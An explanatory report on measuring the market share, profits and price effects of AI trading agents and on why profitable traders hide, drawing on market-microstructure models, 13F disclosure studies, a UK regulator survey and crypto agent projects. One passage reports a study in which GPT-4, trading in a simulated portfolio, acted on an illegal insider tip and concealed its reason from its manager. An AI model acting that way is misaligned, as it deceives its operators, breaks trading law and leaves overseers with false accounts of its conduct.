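# Measuring the Economic Footprint of AI Trading Agents That Avoid Detection

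## What an AI trader's market share can mean

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a learned model to choose trades and can place them without a person approving each one. A learned model is software that gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Some agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while others learn by trial and error from their own trades. Firms and individuals use agents on stock exchanges, in cryptocurrency markets and on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections. An agent's operator is the person or firm that runs it and keeps its profits.

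Regulators and economists would like to know how much of a market these agents account for and how they affect it. Operators mostly have reasons to keep quiet, since rivals who can see a profitable strategy copy it or trade against it. Any estimate therefore rests on indirect evidence. Estimates are also easy to misread, because "share of the market" can mean several quantities, one of which may be four times another on the same day.

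### How an order becomes a trade

Most exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell. For a share that trades at about $10, the book might hold one trader's offer to sell 300 shares at $10.02 and another's bid for 500 shares at $10.00. These are resting orders, which wait in the book until someone accepts the price or the sender cancels. The two-cent gap between the best bid and the best offer is the spread. If a third trader then sends an order to buy 100 shares at the best available price, the exchange matches it with the resting offer, and 100 shares change hands at $10.02. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and normally one of them already had an order in the book when the other's order arrived.

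An incoming order to buy 500 shares would take all 300 offered at $10.02 and the other 200 from the next offer, perhaps at $10.05. The buyer would pay $10.032 per share on average, and the lowest remaining offer would be higher than before. An order's price impact is how far it moves the price.

A market maker is a trader who always keeps a bid and an offer in the book and earns the spread by, for example, buying at $10.00 and selling at $10.02. Market makers lose money to informed traders, who know something about the share's value that the price does not yet reflect. Suppose 2 of every 100 incoming orders, each for one share, come from people who know that the price will soon move 50 cents from its present midpoint of $10.01. The other 98 come from uninformed traders, who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. The market maker earns one cent, half the spread, on each uninformed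 order and loses 49 cents on each informed one. The gains and the losses both total 98 cents, so the market maker just breaks even with a two-cent spread. If informed orders double to 4 in 100, the spread has to double as well, and everyone who sends incoming orders pays more. Informed traders also need uninformed ones. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) draws on models in which unsophisticated traders improve prices by giving informed traders somebody to trade with.

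An informed trader has an edge, meaning a source of trading profit above what the risk taken would earn. Speed can also be an edge, as can arbitrage, which is buying and selling the same or equivalent claims at different prices to lock in the gap. In Crane and Strumpf's data for the month before the 2024 US presidential election, a contract that paid $1 if Donald Trump won averaged 59.5 cents on the prediction market Polymarket and 57.1 cents on its competitor Kalshi. At those averages, a trader who bought the contract on Kalshi and the opposite contract on Polymarket for 40.5 cents would have paid 97.6 cents, before fees, for a guaranteed $1 payout. Programs are well suited to this kind of trade because they can compare two prices many times a second.

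Kalshi is a regulated US exchange with accounts in customers' names. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. The owner of a blockchain account, or wallet, is usually not public, because people can open accounts without registration or identification (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

### Automation, learning and approval

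People often use "AI trading" without distinguishing three properties that a trader can have separately: a program sets the terms of the orders, a learned model picks the trades, and nobody approves each trade individually.

The first property alone is enough to make trading algorithmic. Britain's legal definition of *algorithmic trading*, in the glossary of its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers any program that automatically determines a parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. It excludes software that only routes, confirms or settles orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls professional trading without computer algorithms an exception. A figure for algorithmic trading is therefore close to a figure for professional trading,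 and it reveals little about AI.

Only some automated trading involves learning. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes programs that automate a rule from those that automate a prediction and those that automate the whole process from gathering information to acting on it. When a pension fund manager decides to buy a million shares and a program splits the purchase into hundreds of small orders, the program automates a rule. It places the small orders without human involvement, but the manager chose the trade.

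*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of financial agents, describes four levels of human approval. At Level 0, the software advises and people act. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At Level 2, it acts on its own across a broad range, with periodic human review. At Level 3, people set only goals and constraints. A program that picks trades with a learned model begins to count as an AI trading agent somewhere in Level 1, once it can complete a trade that no person has looked at.

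Some trading systems are hard to classify. For example, a program might trade all day on fixed rules that a language model rewrites every night based on the results. The program is plainly automated, and nobody approves its trades, but whether it uses a learned model seems to depend on the time of day. During trading, it applies conditions like "buy if the price drops 1% in a minute", and an engineer who inspected it would find no learned model. Yet no person wrote the conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, exclude systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" and look for inference from data when a system is being built as well as when it is in use. By that reasoning, the nightly rewriting brings the arrangement within the definition, although the guidelines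 are not binding.

It makes sense to count the program and the AI that writes its rules each night as one AI trading agent, since together they choose the trades. This holds even if an employee reads the new rules each morning, because the employee approves the rules without reviewing the individual trades. A firm in the EU should have such an employee, since ESMA expects firms to approve and record every material change to a trading algorithm and lists altered decision rules and retrained models as examples.

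In the other case, a person asks a chatbot which shares to buy and then types in the orders. A learned model strongly influenced the choice, but no program set the terms of an order or placed a trade. ESMA does not treat a tool that only informs a trader as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either, and Mao and colleagues classify the chatbot as an "advisory agent" at Level 0. The chatbot is therefore not an AI trading agent. But if a hundred thousand people ask the same chatbot about the same share and get the same answer, their orders will push the price one way, and none of that effect will appear in a count of agents.

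If a chatbot fills in an order and a person only presses "confirm", ESMA counts this as algorithmic trading, because a computer determined the price or quantity and the person's approval does not change that. Mao and colleagues call this a "co-pilot" and exclude it from autonomous agents because a person still confirms the order.

| Trader | Program sets order terms | Learned model picks trades | No approval of each trade | AI trading agent |
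|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that splits up a manager's purchase | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed rules, rewritten nightly by a language model | Yes | Yes, overnight | Yes | Yes |
| Person typing in orders on a chatbot's advice | No | It advises | No | No |
| Person confirming orders that a model drafts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Program that learns and trades by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

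A single software setting can determine whether a person confirms a model's orders or the model trades alone. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers build for agents, makes the general point that a system's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. If an operator switches off the confirmation step, the orders that reach the exchange may look exactly the same as before.

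### The four parts of the footprint

Under any given definition of an AI trading agent, the agents' footprint has four parts. Their share of orders is the fraction of all orders that they send, including orders that never lead to a trade. Their share of volume is their fraction of the money or shares traded. Their share of profits is the fraction of trading gains that goes to their operators. Their effect on prices and trading costs is how much spreads, price impact and the accuracy of prices differ from what they would have been without the agents.

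AI agents' share of orders can be much larger than their share of trading value. In a hypothetical example, traders send 10,000 orders to a small market in one day, and agents send 8,000 of them, or 80%. The orders lead to trades worth $100 million. Since each trade has a buyer and a seller, that makes $200 million of buying and selling, and agents account for $40 million of it, or 20%.

The agents send 80% of the market's orders but account for 20% of its volume, counting each side of every trade. Such a gap is ordinary, because a market-making program may cancel and replace its quotes whenever the price of a related share moves, and so send hundreds of orders for each one that somebody accepts.

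Many published figures instead include every trade with an agent on at least one side. If the agents never traded with each other, their $40 million came from $40 million of trades, and their share is 40%. If they traded only with each other, the same $40 million makes up both sides of $20 million of trades, and their share is 20%. If *s* is the share counted by side and *b* is the share of trades with agents on both sides, the share of trades with at least one agent is 2*s* − *b*. With *s* at 20% and *b* at 5%, it is 35%. Converting between the two measures requires knowing how often agents trade with each other, which hidden agents do not reveal.

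A market share is hard to interpret without knowing how it was counted. *The Agentic ETF* (Singh, 2026), which promotes a platform for AI trading, repeats industry estimates that algorithms facilitate about 89% of global trading volume and that 35–45% of this relies on advanced machine learning. Together, these estimates would mean that machine learning models are involved in 31–40% of all trading. But if "facilitate" means that an algorithm was on at least one side of the trade, algorithms' share counted by side could be as low as 44.5%. And "relies on machine learning" could describe a model that picks the trades or one that only forecasts the next hour's market activity for a program like the pension fund's. Neither the 89% nor the 35–45% is an estimate of how much AI agents trade.

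Profits need a separate convention because the gains and losses from trading within a day roughly cancel. Suppose that on the invented day, valuing everything at closing prices, the winners gained $100,000 and the losers lost the same amount. Agents had $60,000 of the gains and $20,000 of the losses, so they took 60% of gross gains and came out $40,000 ahead, or a tenth of a cent for each dollar they traded. Their share of net profit is undefined because the net profit of all traders together is zero.

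The effect on trading costs cannot be calculated from any of the other figures. If shares trade at about $10, the day's $100 million is 10 million shares. If the agents' quotes narrowed the spread from three cents to two, the senders of incoming orders saved half a cent a share, or $50,000. If the agents were so well informed that other market makers widened the spread from two cents to three, those senders paid $50,000 more. The orders, the volume and the agents' profits could be identical in both cases.

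### Few accounts, most of the money

Headcount and volume diverge in real data too. Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of trading in its election markets from 4 October 2024, when it could first list them, to election day on 5 November. They grouped the traders by number of trades. The return in the last column is each group's profit after fees divided by the dollars it traded.

| Trades per trader | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Return |
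|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Traders with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users, or a few hundred accounts on a platform with some 190,000 election traders. They made up 78.7% of dollar volume and were the only group to profit. A survey asking a random sample of Kalshi's users whether they trade with AI would most likely include none of them.

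The 78.7% is a share of gross volume, which adds sales to purchases. Crane and Strumpf also report purchases alone for contracts that favoured one party or the other, which made up about 93% of all buying. The same group made $122.1 million of those $313.6 million in purchases, or 39%. Turnover presumably explains much of the difference, since a trader who keeps buying and selling the same contract adds to gross volume without committing much new money. Consistent with this, about 92% of the group's volume came from traders who held substantial positions on both sides of a contract, as market makers do. Even 39% is nearly two hundred times the group's share of users.

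The number of accounts is also an imperfect measure of the number of traders. Crane and Strumpf note that in the same weeks, a single trader on Polymarket used several accounts to build a bet on Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million. Counting accounts can also undercount agents, since a firm can run fifty of them through one account.

### Profit is not output

GDP measures the goods and services that people produce, so an AI trader's "economic footprint" is not comparable to it. Statisticians leave out gains from buying low and selling high because one trader's gain can be another's loss. On Kalshi, for example, a contract pays $1 to whichever side turns out to be right, so an agent that makes $40,000 leaves other traders $40,000 poorer, and the exchange takes its fee out of the total. With shares, all holders can gain at once because companies grow. But that growth goes to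 whoever holds the shares, and a trader who beats the market does so at the expense of others who do worse.

Agents provide some real services. A market maker who lets a saver sell at once earns the spread for it, and national accounts treat such dealers' margins as output. More accurate prices can also help companies and households make better decisions. These benefits are part of the footprint's effect on prices and costs, and have no fixed relation to profits. If an arbitrage program closes a price gap between two exchanges one millisecond before a rival would have, its operator collects the whole gap, while everyone else gets correct prices one millisecond sooner. Adding up agents' profits therefore gives an idea of how much they take from other traders, but almost no idea of how much they contribute.

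### The missing list

Crane and Strumpf had records that linked each trade to an anonymous account and each account to a home zip code, which is more than most outside researchers get. Yet they could conclude only that a user with thousands of trades was either monitoring the market continuously or trading by algorithm. They could not tell which from the records, or whether an algorithm had learned its strategy. A stock exchange's public data usually give the price, size and time of each trade but not the account behind it. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), Itay Goldstein says that he and his co-authors study collusion among learning algorithms in simulated markets rather than real ones partly because there is no "available data on which market players are relying on which algorithms".

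## Why profitable traders hide

Operators could supply the missing data themselves, but those who make the most money have the most to lose by doing so. A trading edge can produce only a limited profit, and once other traders learn of it, they trade on it too or buy ahead of the trader who found it. Traders who can hide easily will therefore do so, and the most profitable agents will be the least visible. If this is right, a survey of visible agents misses the ones that matter most. The argument holds better for some kinds of trading than for others, and most of the evidence comes from hedge funds and other investors who faced the same problem before AI agents existed.

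### How much one informed trader can earn

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard model of informed trading. In its simplest version, there is one round of trading in a share whose true value, *v*, has mean *p*₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. One trader, the insider, knows *v* and orders *x* shares. Uninformed traders, called noise traders, place a combined order of *u* shares, which has mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers see only the total, *x* + *u*. Because they compete with each other, they set the price at their best estimate of *v* given that total.

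The insider's difficulty is that buying raises the price. Suppose market makers add an amount λ to the price for every share in the total order. An insider who buys *x* shares then expects to pay *p*₀ + λ*x* for each and to make a profit of *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*). The profit is greatest when the insider's order closes half the gap between *p*₀ and *v*. Market makers, for their part, choose λ so that the price is right on average, given how heavily the insider trades. Only one solution with straight-line rules satisfies both sides:

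- Insider's order: *x* = (σᵤ / σᵥ) × (*v* − *p*₀)
- Price: *p* = *p*₀ + λ(*x* + *u*), with λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)
- Insider's expected profit: ½ × σᵤ × σᵥ

For example, take a share with an expected value of $50, a σᵥ of $1 and a σᵤ of 10,000 shares. Every 10,000 shares bought raise the price by 50 cents. An insider who knows the share is worth $51 buys 10,000 at an expected price of $50.50 and makes $5,000. Buying 20,000 shares would push the expected price to $51 and leave no profit. The average profit over all possible share values is also $5,000, half of 10,000 × $1.

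The edge is therefore limited even for an insider with unlimited money and no rivals, and the limit depends on how much other people trade. If noise trading doubles, the insider orders twice as many shares and earns twice as much. Smith shows in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3* that price volatility stays the same because the larger informed order and the extra noise offset each other exactly. Somebody who watched only the price could not tell whether the insider was making $5,000 or $10,000.

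Kyle describes noise trading as "camouflage". If the exchange put the insider's name on the order, market makers who saw 10,000 shares would infer that each share was worth $51 and refuse to sell for less, so the order that earned $5,000 would earn nothing.

### What a rival costs

Market makers are not the only danger. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, study Kyle's market with *n* informed traders in place of one. If all of them know the value exactly, each expects to earn σᵤσᵥ / ((*n* + 1)√*n*). With one trader that is 0.500 of σᵤσᵥ, and with two it is 0.236 each. In the $50 example, the figures are:

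| Informed traders | Profit of each | Combined profit | Share of the gap to the true value that their orders close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1/2 |
| 2 | $2,357 | $4,714 | 2/3 |
| 5 | $745 | $3,727 | 5/6 |
| 10 | $287 | $2,875 | 10/11 |

When two traders know that the share is worth $51, each buys about 7,070 shares, fewer than the 10,000 that a lone insider would buy. Together they buy more than 14,000, which raises the expected price to $50.67. The first trader's profit falls by $2,643, of which $2,357 goes to the rival and $286 stays with noise traders, who trade at better prices. The trader who found the edge therefore loses more than half its value if it leaks, while informed traders' combined profit falls by only 6%. This gives traders a strong motive for secrecy, but it also means that someone can estimate the combined profit without knowing exactly how many agents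 share an edge.

The damage from competition depends on how alike the rivals are. Dridi and Germain find that when at least four traders have somewhat inaccurate information with independent errors, each can earn more than if all of them knew the value exactly, because their orders differ and they compete less fiercely. Ten operators who run the same model on the same news are closer to the case in the table than ten who collect their own data.

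Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, describe a case in which a rival increases a trader's profit. In their model, market makers know how much noise trading there is and informed traders do not. When this uncertainty is extreme, a lone trader, or a group acting as one, trades so cautiously that its profit approaches zero. Two competing traders are less cautious, and each can earn more than the colluding pair would earn in total. This requires noise trading to sometimes almost disappear without the informed traders knowing. When there is little uncertainty, rivals reduce profits, as usual.

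### Why some edge survives

Some trading edges must last, even though rivals erode every edge they find. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) explains why. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could discover, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would have nothing to reflect. But if nobody did research, the first person to start would profit. The market settles between these extremes, where the gain from being informed just covers its cost. In the paper's model, random changes in the supply of the asset, like Kyle's noise traders, keep everyone else from working out the information from the price.

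In this model, prices become more informative when information becomes cheaper. If AI agents make research cheaper, trading edges should shrink but not disappear. The model also implies that part of an informed trader's gain only pays for data, staff and computing, so an agent that makes $40,000 from its trades may have cost nearly that much to run.

### What happened when investors had to show their positions

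US law provides a test of how much secrecy is worth. Managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares and similar securities must report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter. The report, Form 13F, is public and due within 45 days after the quarter ends.

Kang, Sinclair and Xeno (2023), in *Does Portfolio Disclosure Make Money Smarter?*, cite two estimates of how much disclosure lowers hedge funds' returns. Shi (2017) found that returns fell by 2.7 percentage points a year after funds began to disclose. Cao, Du, Yang and Zhang (2018) found that a single copycat reduced the returns of the fund it copied by 2.56 points a year. Some of the drop Shi found may be due to fund size, since managers start to file once they grow past the threshold, and large funds often struggle to keep up their returns. The copycat estimate is more direct evidence that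 rivals lower a fund's returns.

A manager can ask the SEC for permission to keep a position confidential and can leave it off the form while waiting for an answer. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*, collected these requests from 1999 to 2007, using the amended forms that managers later had to file. Hedge funds were about 30% of the institutions and made 56% of the confidential filings. Over the following 12 months, their hidden stocks beat their disclosed ones by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, annualised. The funds also took almost three times as long to finish buying the hidden stocks. The insider in Kyle's model also trades a little at a time in the version with many rounds of trading.

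Hidden stocks might have done better because funds hide their best ideas, whether or not hiding helps. The SEC's refusals help test whether hiding itself matters. When the SEC turned down a request and a fund had to disclose early, the stock rose by about 1% on average. Prices did not react significantly when funds disclosed voluntarily after a similar delay. The forced disclosures evidently gave the market new information while the funds may still have wanted to buy.

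In August 2007 D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager that relies on quantitative models and so has much in common with the operator of an AI agent, filed an entirely blank form. It argued that copycats were imitating its strategies and could trade ahead of its large positions. The SEC refused to let it keep its holdings secret, and in October the firm disclosed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. A manager who is good at picking a few stocks needs to hide only those, but a firm whose edge is a set of rules that a computer applies to thousands of stocks has reason to hide its whole portfolio, because all of it is a clue to the rules.

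Other funds seem to have hidden trades without asking. In *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?*, Cao, Da and colleagues (2025) studied 2,043 corrections that hedge funds made to earlier 13F reports from 1999 to 2018. The affected stocks beat others with similar risks by 9.13% a year, which would not be expected if the errors were all honest. The excess return was 0.185% a day between the original report and the correction, and 0.422% a day for corrections filed in the next quarter. Cao and colleagues infer that some funds misreported their holdings to hide unfinished purchases.

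The evidence about intent is indirect. Many restatements surely correct real mistakes, and the average gain to a fund's whole portfolio was not statistically significant. Still, funds had little to fear, because Cao and colleagues found no case of the SEC penalising a fund over a restatement. They also found that the stocks kept rising for five days after the correction. A fund that has finished buying gains when copycats push up the price, so it may want to hide a position in February and reveal it in May.

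Academic publication is another kind of disclosure. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 stock characteristics that researchers had found to predict returns. Portfolios built on them earned 26% less after the period the original researchers had studied and 58% less after publication. The first decline covers patterns that were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

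### Hiding inside the order flow

Quarterly reports reveal trades weeks later, but orders can give a trader away within minutes. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) models traders who know nothing about an asset and profit by detecting what informed investors have just bought. After the first of two trading rounds, these "back-runners" receive an imperfect estimate of the informed investors' total order, and in the second round they trade alongside those investors.

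If the estimate were perfect and informed investors followed a fixed rule like the one in Kyle's model, back-runners could deduce what the investors knew and compete for the second round's profit. Informed investors therefore add a random amount to their first order. An investor whose information justifies buying 10,000 shares might buy 13,000 one time and 6,000 another. They lose money on this distortion in the first round but protect their profit in the second. In equilibrium these effects balance, so no size of first order is better than another.

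Randomising is worthwhile only if back-runners' estimates are accurate enough, but they don't have to be very accurate. Yang and Zhu use a Swedish dataset with ten high-frequency traders as a guide to the number of back-runners. With ten, randomising is worthwhile even when the typical error in the estimate is about as large as the typical order from noise traders. To an outsider, the random part of an informed order may look just like noise trading, so investors who randomise create some of the noise that hides their trades.

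Yang and Zhu cite evidence that both behaviours occur. In the Swedish data, certain high-frequency traders at first traded against a large institution's order, but switched to trading in the same direction if the order went on long enough. Another study found that brokers' clients paid more to complete large orders when the pieces had regular sizes and went out at regular intervals. A program can easily vary the size and timing of its orders, and an AI agent that learned from its own trading costs might start to do so without instructions.

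Informed traders can also hide by choosing when to trade. Under US rules, an investor who buys more than 5% of a company and plans to influence how it is run must file a report that lists the investor's recent trades. The share price tends to rise on the news, so these activist investors know something valuable while they are buying. *Do Prices Reveal the Presence of Informed Trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2015) uses the reports to find the days on which activists bought, then calculates standard measures of informed trading for those days, including spreads and price impact.

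Measures of informed trading were lower than usual when activists were buying, although they should have been higher because market makers protect themselves from people who know more. Activists tended to buy when the market was busy and trading was cheap, and they often used resting orders, which analysts usually associate with market makers. A researcher using only public data to find the days with the most informed trading would have tended to pick the wrong ones. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find AI agents by looking for signs that other traders are guarding against them.

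### Profitable agents with less to hide

Some edges survive disclosure because knowing about them is not enough to copy them. For example, anyone can look for arbitrage between Kalshi and Polymarket because both exchanges show their prices, but the profit goes to whoever is fastest or already has money on both. Such a trader might guard its code but would lose little if others knew its strategy. Market makers with a lot of capital are in a similar position. Visible profits therefore probably come disproportionately from speed and capital, and hidden profits from information and prediction.

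Copying can also fail when the trades are public. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined 1.54 million Polymarket wallets, using 2026 data up to 17 October. About 69% had lost money, and the top 1% had made 89.2% of all gains. Jia and Sun then built a program to copy 1,101 wallets with good records. It placed $1 orders within five minutes of the original trade and paid at most 5 cents more per share.

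In October the program made 20 purchases with real money and lost $3.04. Thirteen of the 20 cost more per share than the original trade, five cost about the same and two cost less. In a simulation with 283 purchases, the program gained $44.18, but it would have lost money without the $56.07 it made from a single event.

The higher prices explain little of the real loss. The average difference was 0.6 cents a share, or roughly one cent per dollar at the prices of the ten trades that Jia and Sun list, while the program lost 15 cents per dollar. Most of the rest must have come from fees and losing bets, and in 20 trades the losing bets may be chance. The experiment is too small to show that copying never works, but it makes it hard to believe that anyone can profit just by following a public list of winners.

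A copier who loses money can still harm the trader being copied. More than half of the actions that Jia and Sun recorded for the selected wallets were additions to an existing position. If followers buy quickly after the first purchase, the trader pays more for the later ones. An operator whose agent buys in stages therefore has a reason to spread its trades over several wallets, even if none of its imitators profits.

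Hiding can also take effort or reduce profit. Stock exchanges' public data usually leave out accounts by default, but a 13F filer that wanted to keep positions confidential had to justify its request for each one, and the SEC refused about one in six of the requests that Agarwal and colleagues first collected. A trader who randomises orders gives up profit on some trades to protect it on others. Hiding may not be worthwhile for a trader whose edge is small or lasts only a few seconds.

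Some operators want attention because they make money from clients as well as from trades. Kang and colleagues found that investors chose better among hedge funds that disclosed their holdings. Among those funds, the ones that attracted the most new money later outperformed those that attracted the least, and the gap was 3.5 percentage points a year larger than among funds that did not disclose. A skilled manager may therefore lose some returns to copycats but gain clients. The operators of some crypto agents actively seek publicity, while many hedge funds do not report their returns to commercial databases.

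Operators who manage other people's money may face risks whether they publish their trading strategy or hide it. Researchers at Cornell Tech studied programs that pool crypto users' funds and trade for them, according to DL News' *Popular collective crypto trading strategy is vulnerable to losses and insider exploitation*. In simulations based on past trades on Uniswap, a large crypto exchange, outsiders could take much of the profit from a program whose strategy was public. When the strategy was private, insiders could trade ahead of the users whose money it managed.

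An agent thus has the strongest reason to hide when its edge is information or a prediction method that others could use and its operator trades only with its own money. But an unnoticed agent is not necessarily profitable. Two-thirds of Polymarket's wallets have lost money, which suggests that most unnoticed traders are not secretly rich.

### Hiding from rivals, regulators and operators

The hedge funds that requested confidentiality disclosed their holdings to the SEC and hid them only from the market, while the funds that misreported on purpose hid theirs from both. An operator whose only worry is copycats can report to a regulator in confidence without losing its advantage, as long as nothing leaks.

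Operators who break the law hide for a different reason. Someone who places fake orders to move a price needs to hide from the regulator whether or not the scheme makes money. A confidential reporting system may therefore work well for honest firms with valuable strategies but badly for manipulators.

An AI agent might also hide things from its own operator. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio, traded on an illegal insider tip and usually concealed the reason from its manager. An operator deceived this way could give a regulator an honest but false account of why its agent trades. It could still use its account statements to report how much the agent trades and earns.

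## What declared agents show, and the bias in counting them

The simplest way to estimate how much AI agents trade is to ask firms whether they use them, or to count the projects that advertise them. Both methods reach only operators who are willing to disclose their agents. They also tend to measure something other than trading, such as the number of firms or software tools, or the price of a token.

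### A survey of firms

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The Bank of England published the latest results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Participation was voluntary, according to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies in the sample, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents.

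| Answer | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% | 84 |
| Have agents that act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Have agents that need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Have agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |
| Use agents to execute trades, or plan to within a year | 9% at most | 9 at most |

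The 2% may leave out some AI trading agents that could belong in the 46%. For example, a program allowed to buy up to $50,000 of shares a day from an approved list acts within predefined rules, but nobody reviews its individual trades. The 9% is a better guide because it concerns trading, though it is an upper limit that includes plans for the coming year. Even so, it may miss firms whose learned models have picked trades for years, if those firms don't think of the models as "agents".

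The comparison with the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), is shaky. The share of firms using AI rose from 75% to 86%, but the 2024 sample had only 118 firms, and the regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit such comparisons. The 2024 definition of AI was also broad enough that a bank could count as an AI user because it had a model that flagged suspicious card payments. The most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, a standard method for making predictions from tables of data.

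Both editions also give 2% for the most autonomous systems, but the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed. For example, if 100 firms have ten AI uses each and 20 of those firms have one fully autonomous use each, then 2% of uses are autonomous but 20% of firms have one. If two firms have ten each instead, both figures are 2%.

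These percentages don't measure how much agents trade, because they count every firm once, whatever its size. Suppose nine of the 105 firms let agents execute trades. If the nine are small wealth managers, they might account for 0.1% of the value that the whole group trades. If they include two of the largest market makers, they might account for 40%. Volume may be as concentrated among firms as it was among Kalshi's users, so a survey can easily miss the firms that trade the most. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, describes the use of AI in autonomous trading as limited. The survey supports that description for the number of firms, but not for volume.

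The choice of firms makes the problem worse. In 2024, 87 of the 118 respondents were UK banks, international banks and insurers. The other 31 included lenders, payment companies and exchanges as well as asset managers and brokers, so few of them can have been hedge funds. The survey covers only firms that the Bank or the FCA regulates, so it leaves out individuals with crypto wallets. Fear of being copied probably deters firms less here than elsewhere, since the regulators publish only anonymous totals, but a busy trading firm can still ignore a voluntary questionnaire.

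Public statements by large firms fill a little of this gap. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. If the article is right, several of the largest traders are not running AI trading agents, at least not openly. The policy probably applies to newer agents built on language models, because quantitative funds let statistical models choose trades long before anyone called them agents.

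### What "80% use AI agents" counts

According to the headline of the same Chinese article, 80% of financial institutions use AI agents. The figure comes from the 84 or so firms in the table above. Another 91 firms answered the survey but did not complete its section on agents. If none of them had agents, the share among all respondents would be 43%, and if all of them did, it would be 89%. Firms that had deployed agents may also have been more willing to answer a long list of questions about them.

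Most of the agents do not trade. According to DIGIT, the most widely deployed types help employees with office work and write code. An assistant that summarises meetings at an insurance company therefore counts towards the 80%.

Other surveys give very different figures. CIO Dive, a technology news site, cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That would be 58% of all firms, against 2% in the British survey. The word "autonomy" could explain much of the difference, since an agent that acts within predefined rules is autonomous in a loose sense, and 46% of the British firms have one. Finastra, a company that sells technology to banks, found that 99% of British financial firms use AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*. Large figures like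 these rarely measure the number of trades.

### Crypto projects that advertise an agent

Private firms' systems are hard to count, but many crypto projects advertise theirs. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined projects in decentralised finance (DeFi), where people trade and lend through programs on a blockchain instead of through a bank or broker. They began with 1,900 projects that a token-price website had tagged as AI and 182 ventures from a fundraising database. Of these, 1,035 ran on open blockchains, existed mainly for investment and presented themselves as using AI. A project could meet the last condition by advertising AI it did not have.

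Yu and colleagues then excluded bots that people run for themselves and chose ten projects, favouring large ones while covering different strategies. Five give advice or simulate trades, and two follow passive strategies such as earning yield on deposits. Only three (Eliza, Axelrod and Alpha Arena) actively trade pooled funds. The ten are not a random sample, so the share of all 1,035 projects that trade may not be 30%.

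The three traders were also small. On 30 November 2025, Eliza had $138,957 under management and Alpha Arena had $42,400. Axelrod's treasury, the pool of assets that the project manages, never held more than $2,244, yet Axelrod's tokens were worth $22.7 million in total at their peak. Tokens are tradeable digital assets that anyone can buy in the hope that their price will rise. Published valuations of AI agent tokens, which peaked above $3 billion in total, therefore reflect what buyers hoped for and are weak evidence of how much the agents traded.

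Yu and colleagues could not confirm that a program had made even the visible trades. Four of the ten projects had public wallet addresses, but the records showed "what an agent did, but not who or what initiated the action". Every blockchain transaction carries a digital signature made with the wallet's secret key. If a program and its owner both have the key, a transaction signed by either looks the same.

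Developers' accounts give some idea of what usually happens. People had launched more than 17,000 agents on the Virtuals platform by September 2025, but its team said most were simple connections to other software and few could carry out advanced trades. On ElizaOS, the software behind Eliza, trading is an optional add-on, and outsiders cannot see which add-ons an agent has. Its team said language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams have an interest in promoting their platforms, which makes these admissions more believable.

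### Who gained and who lost

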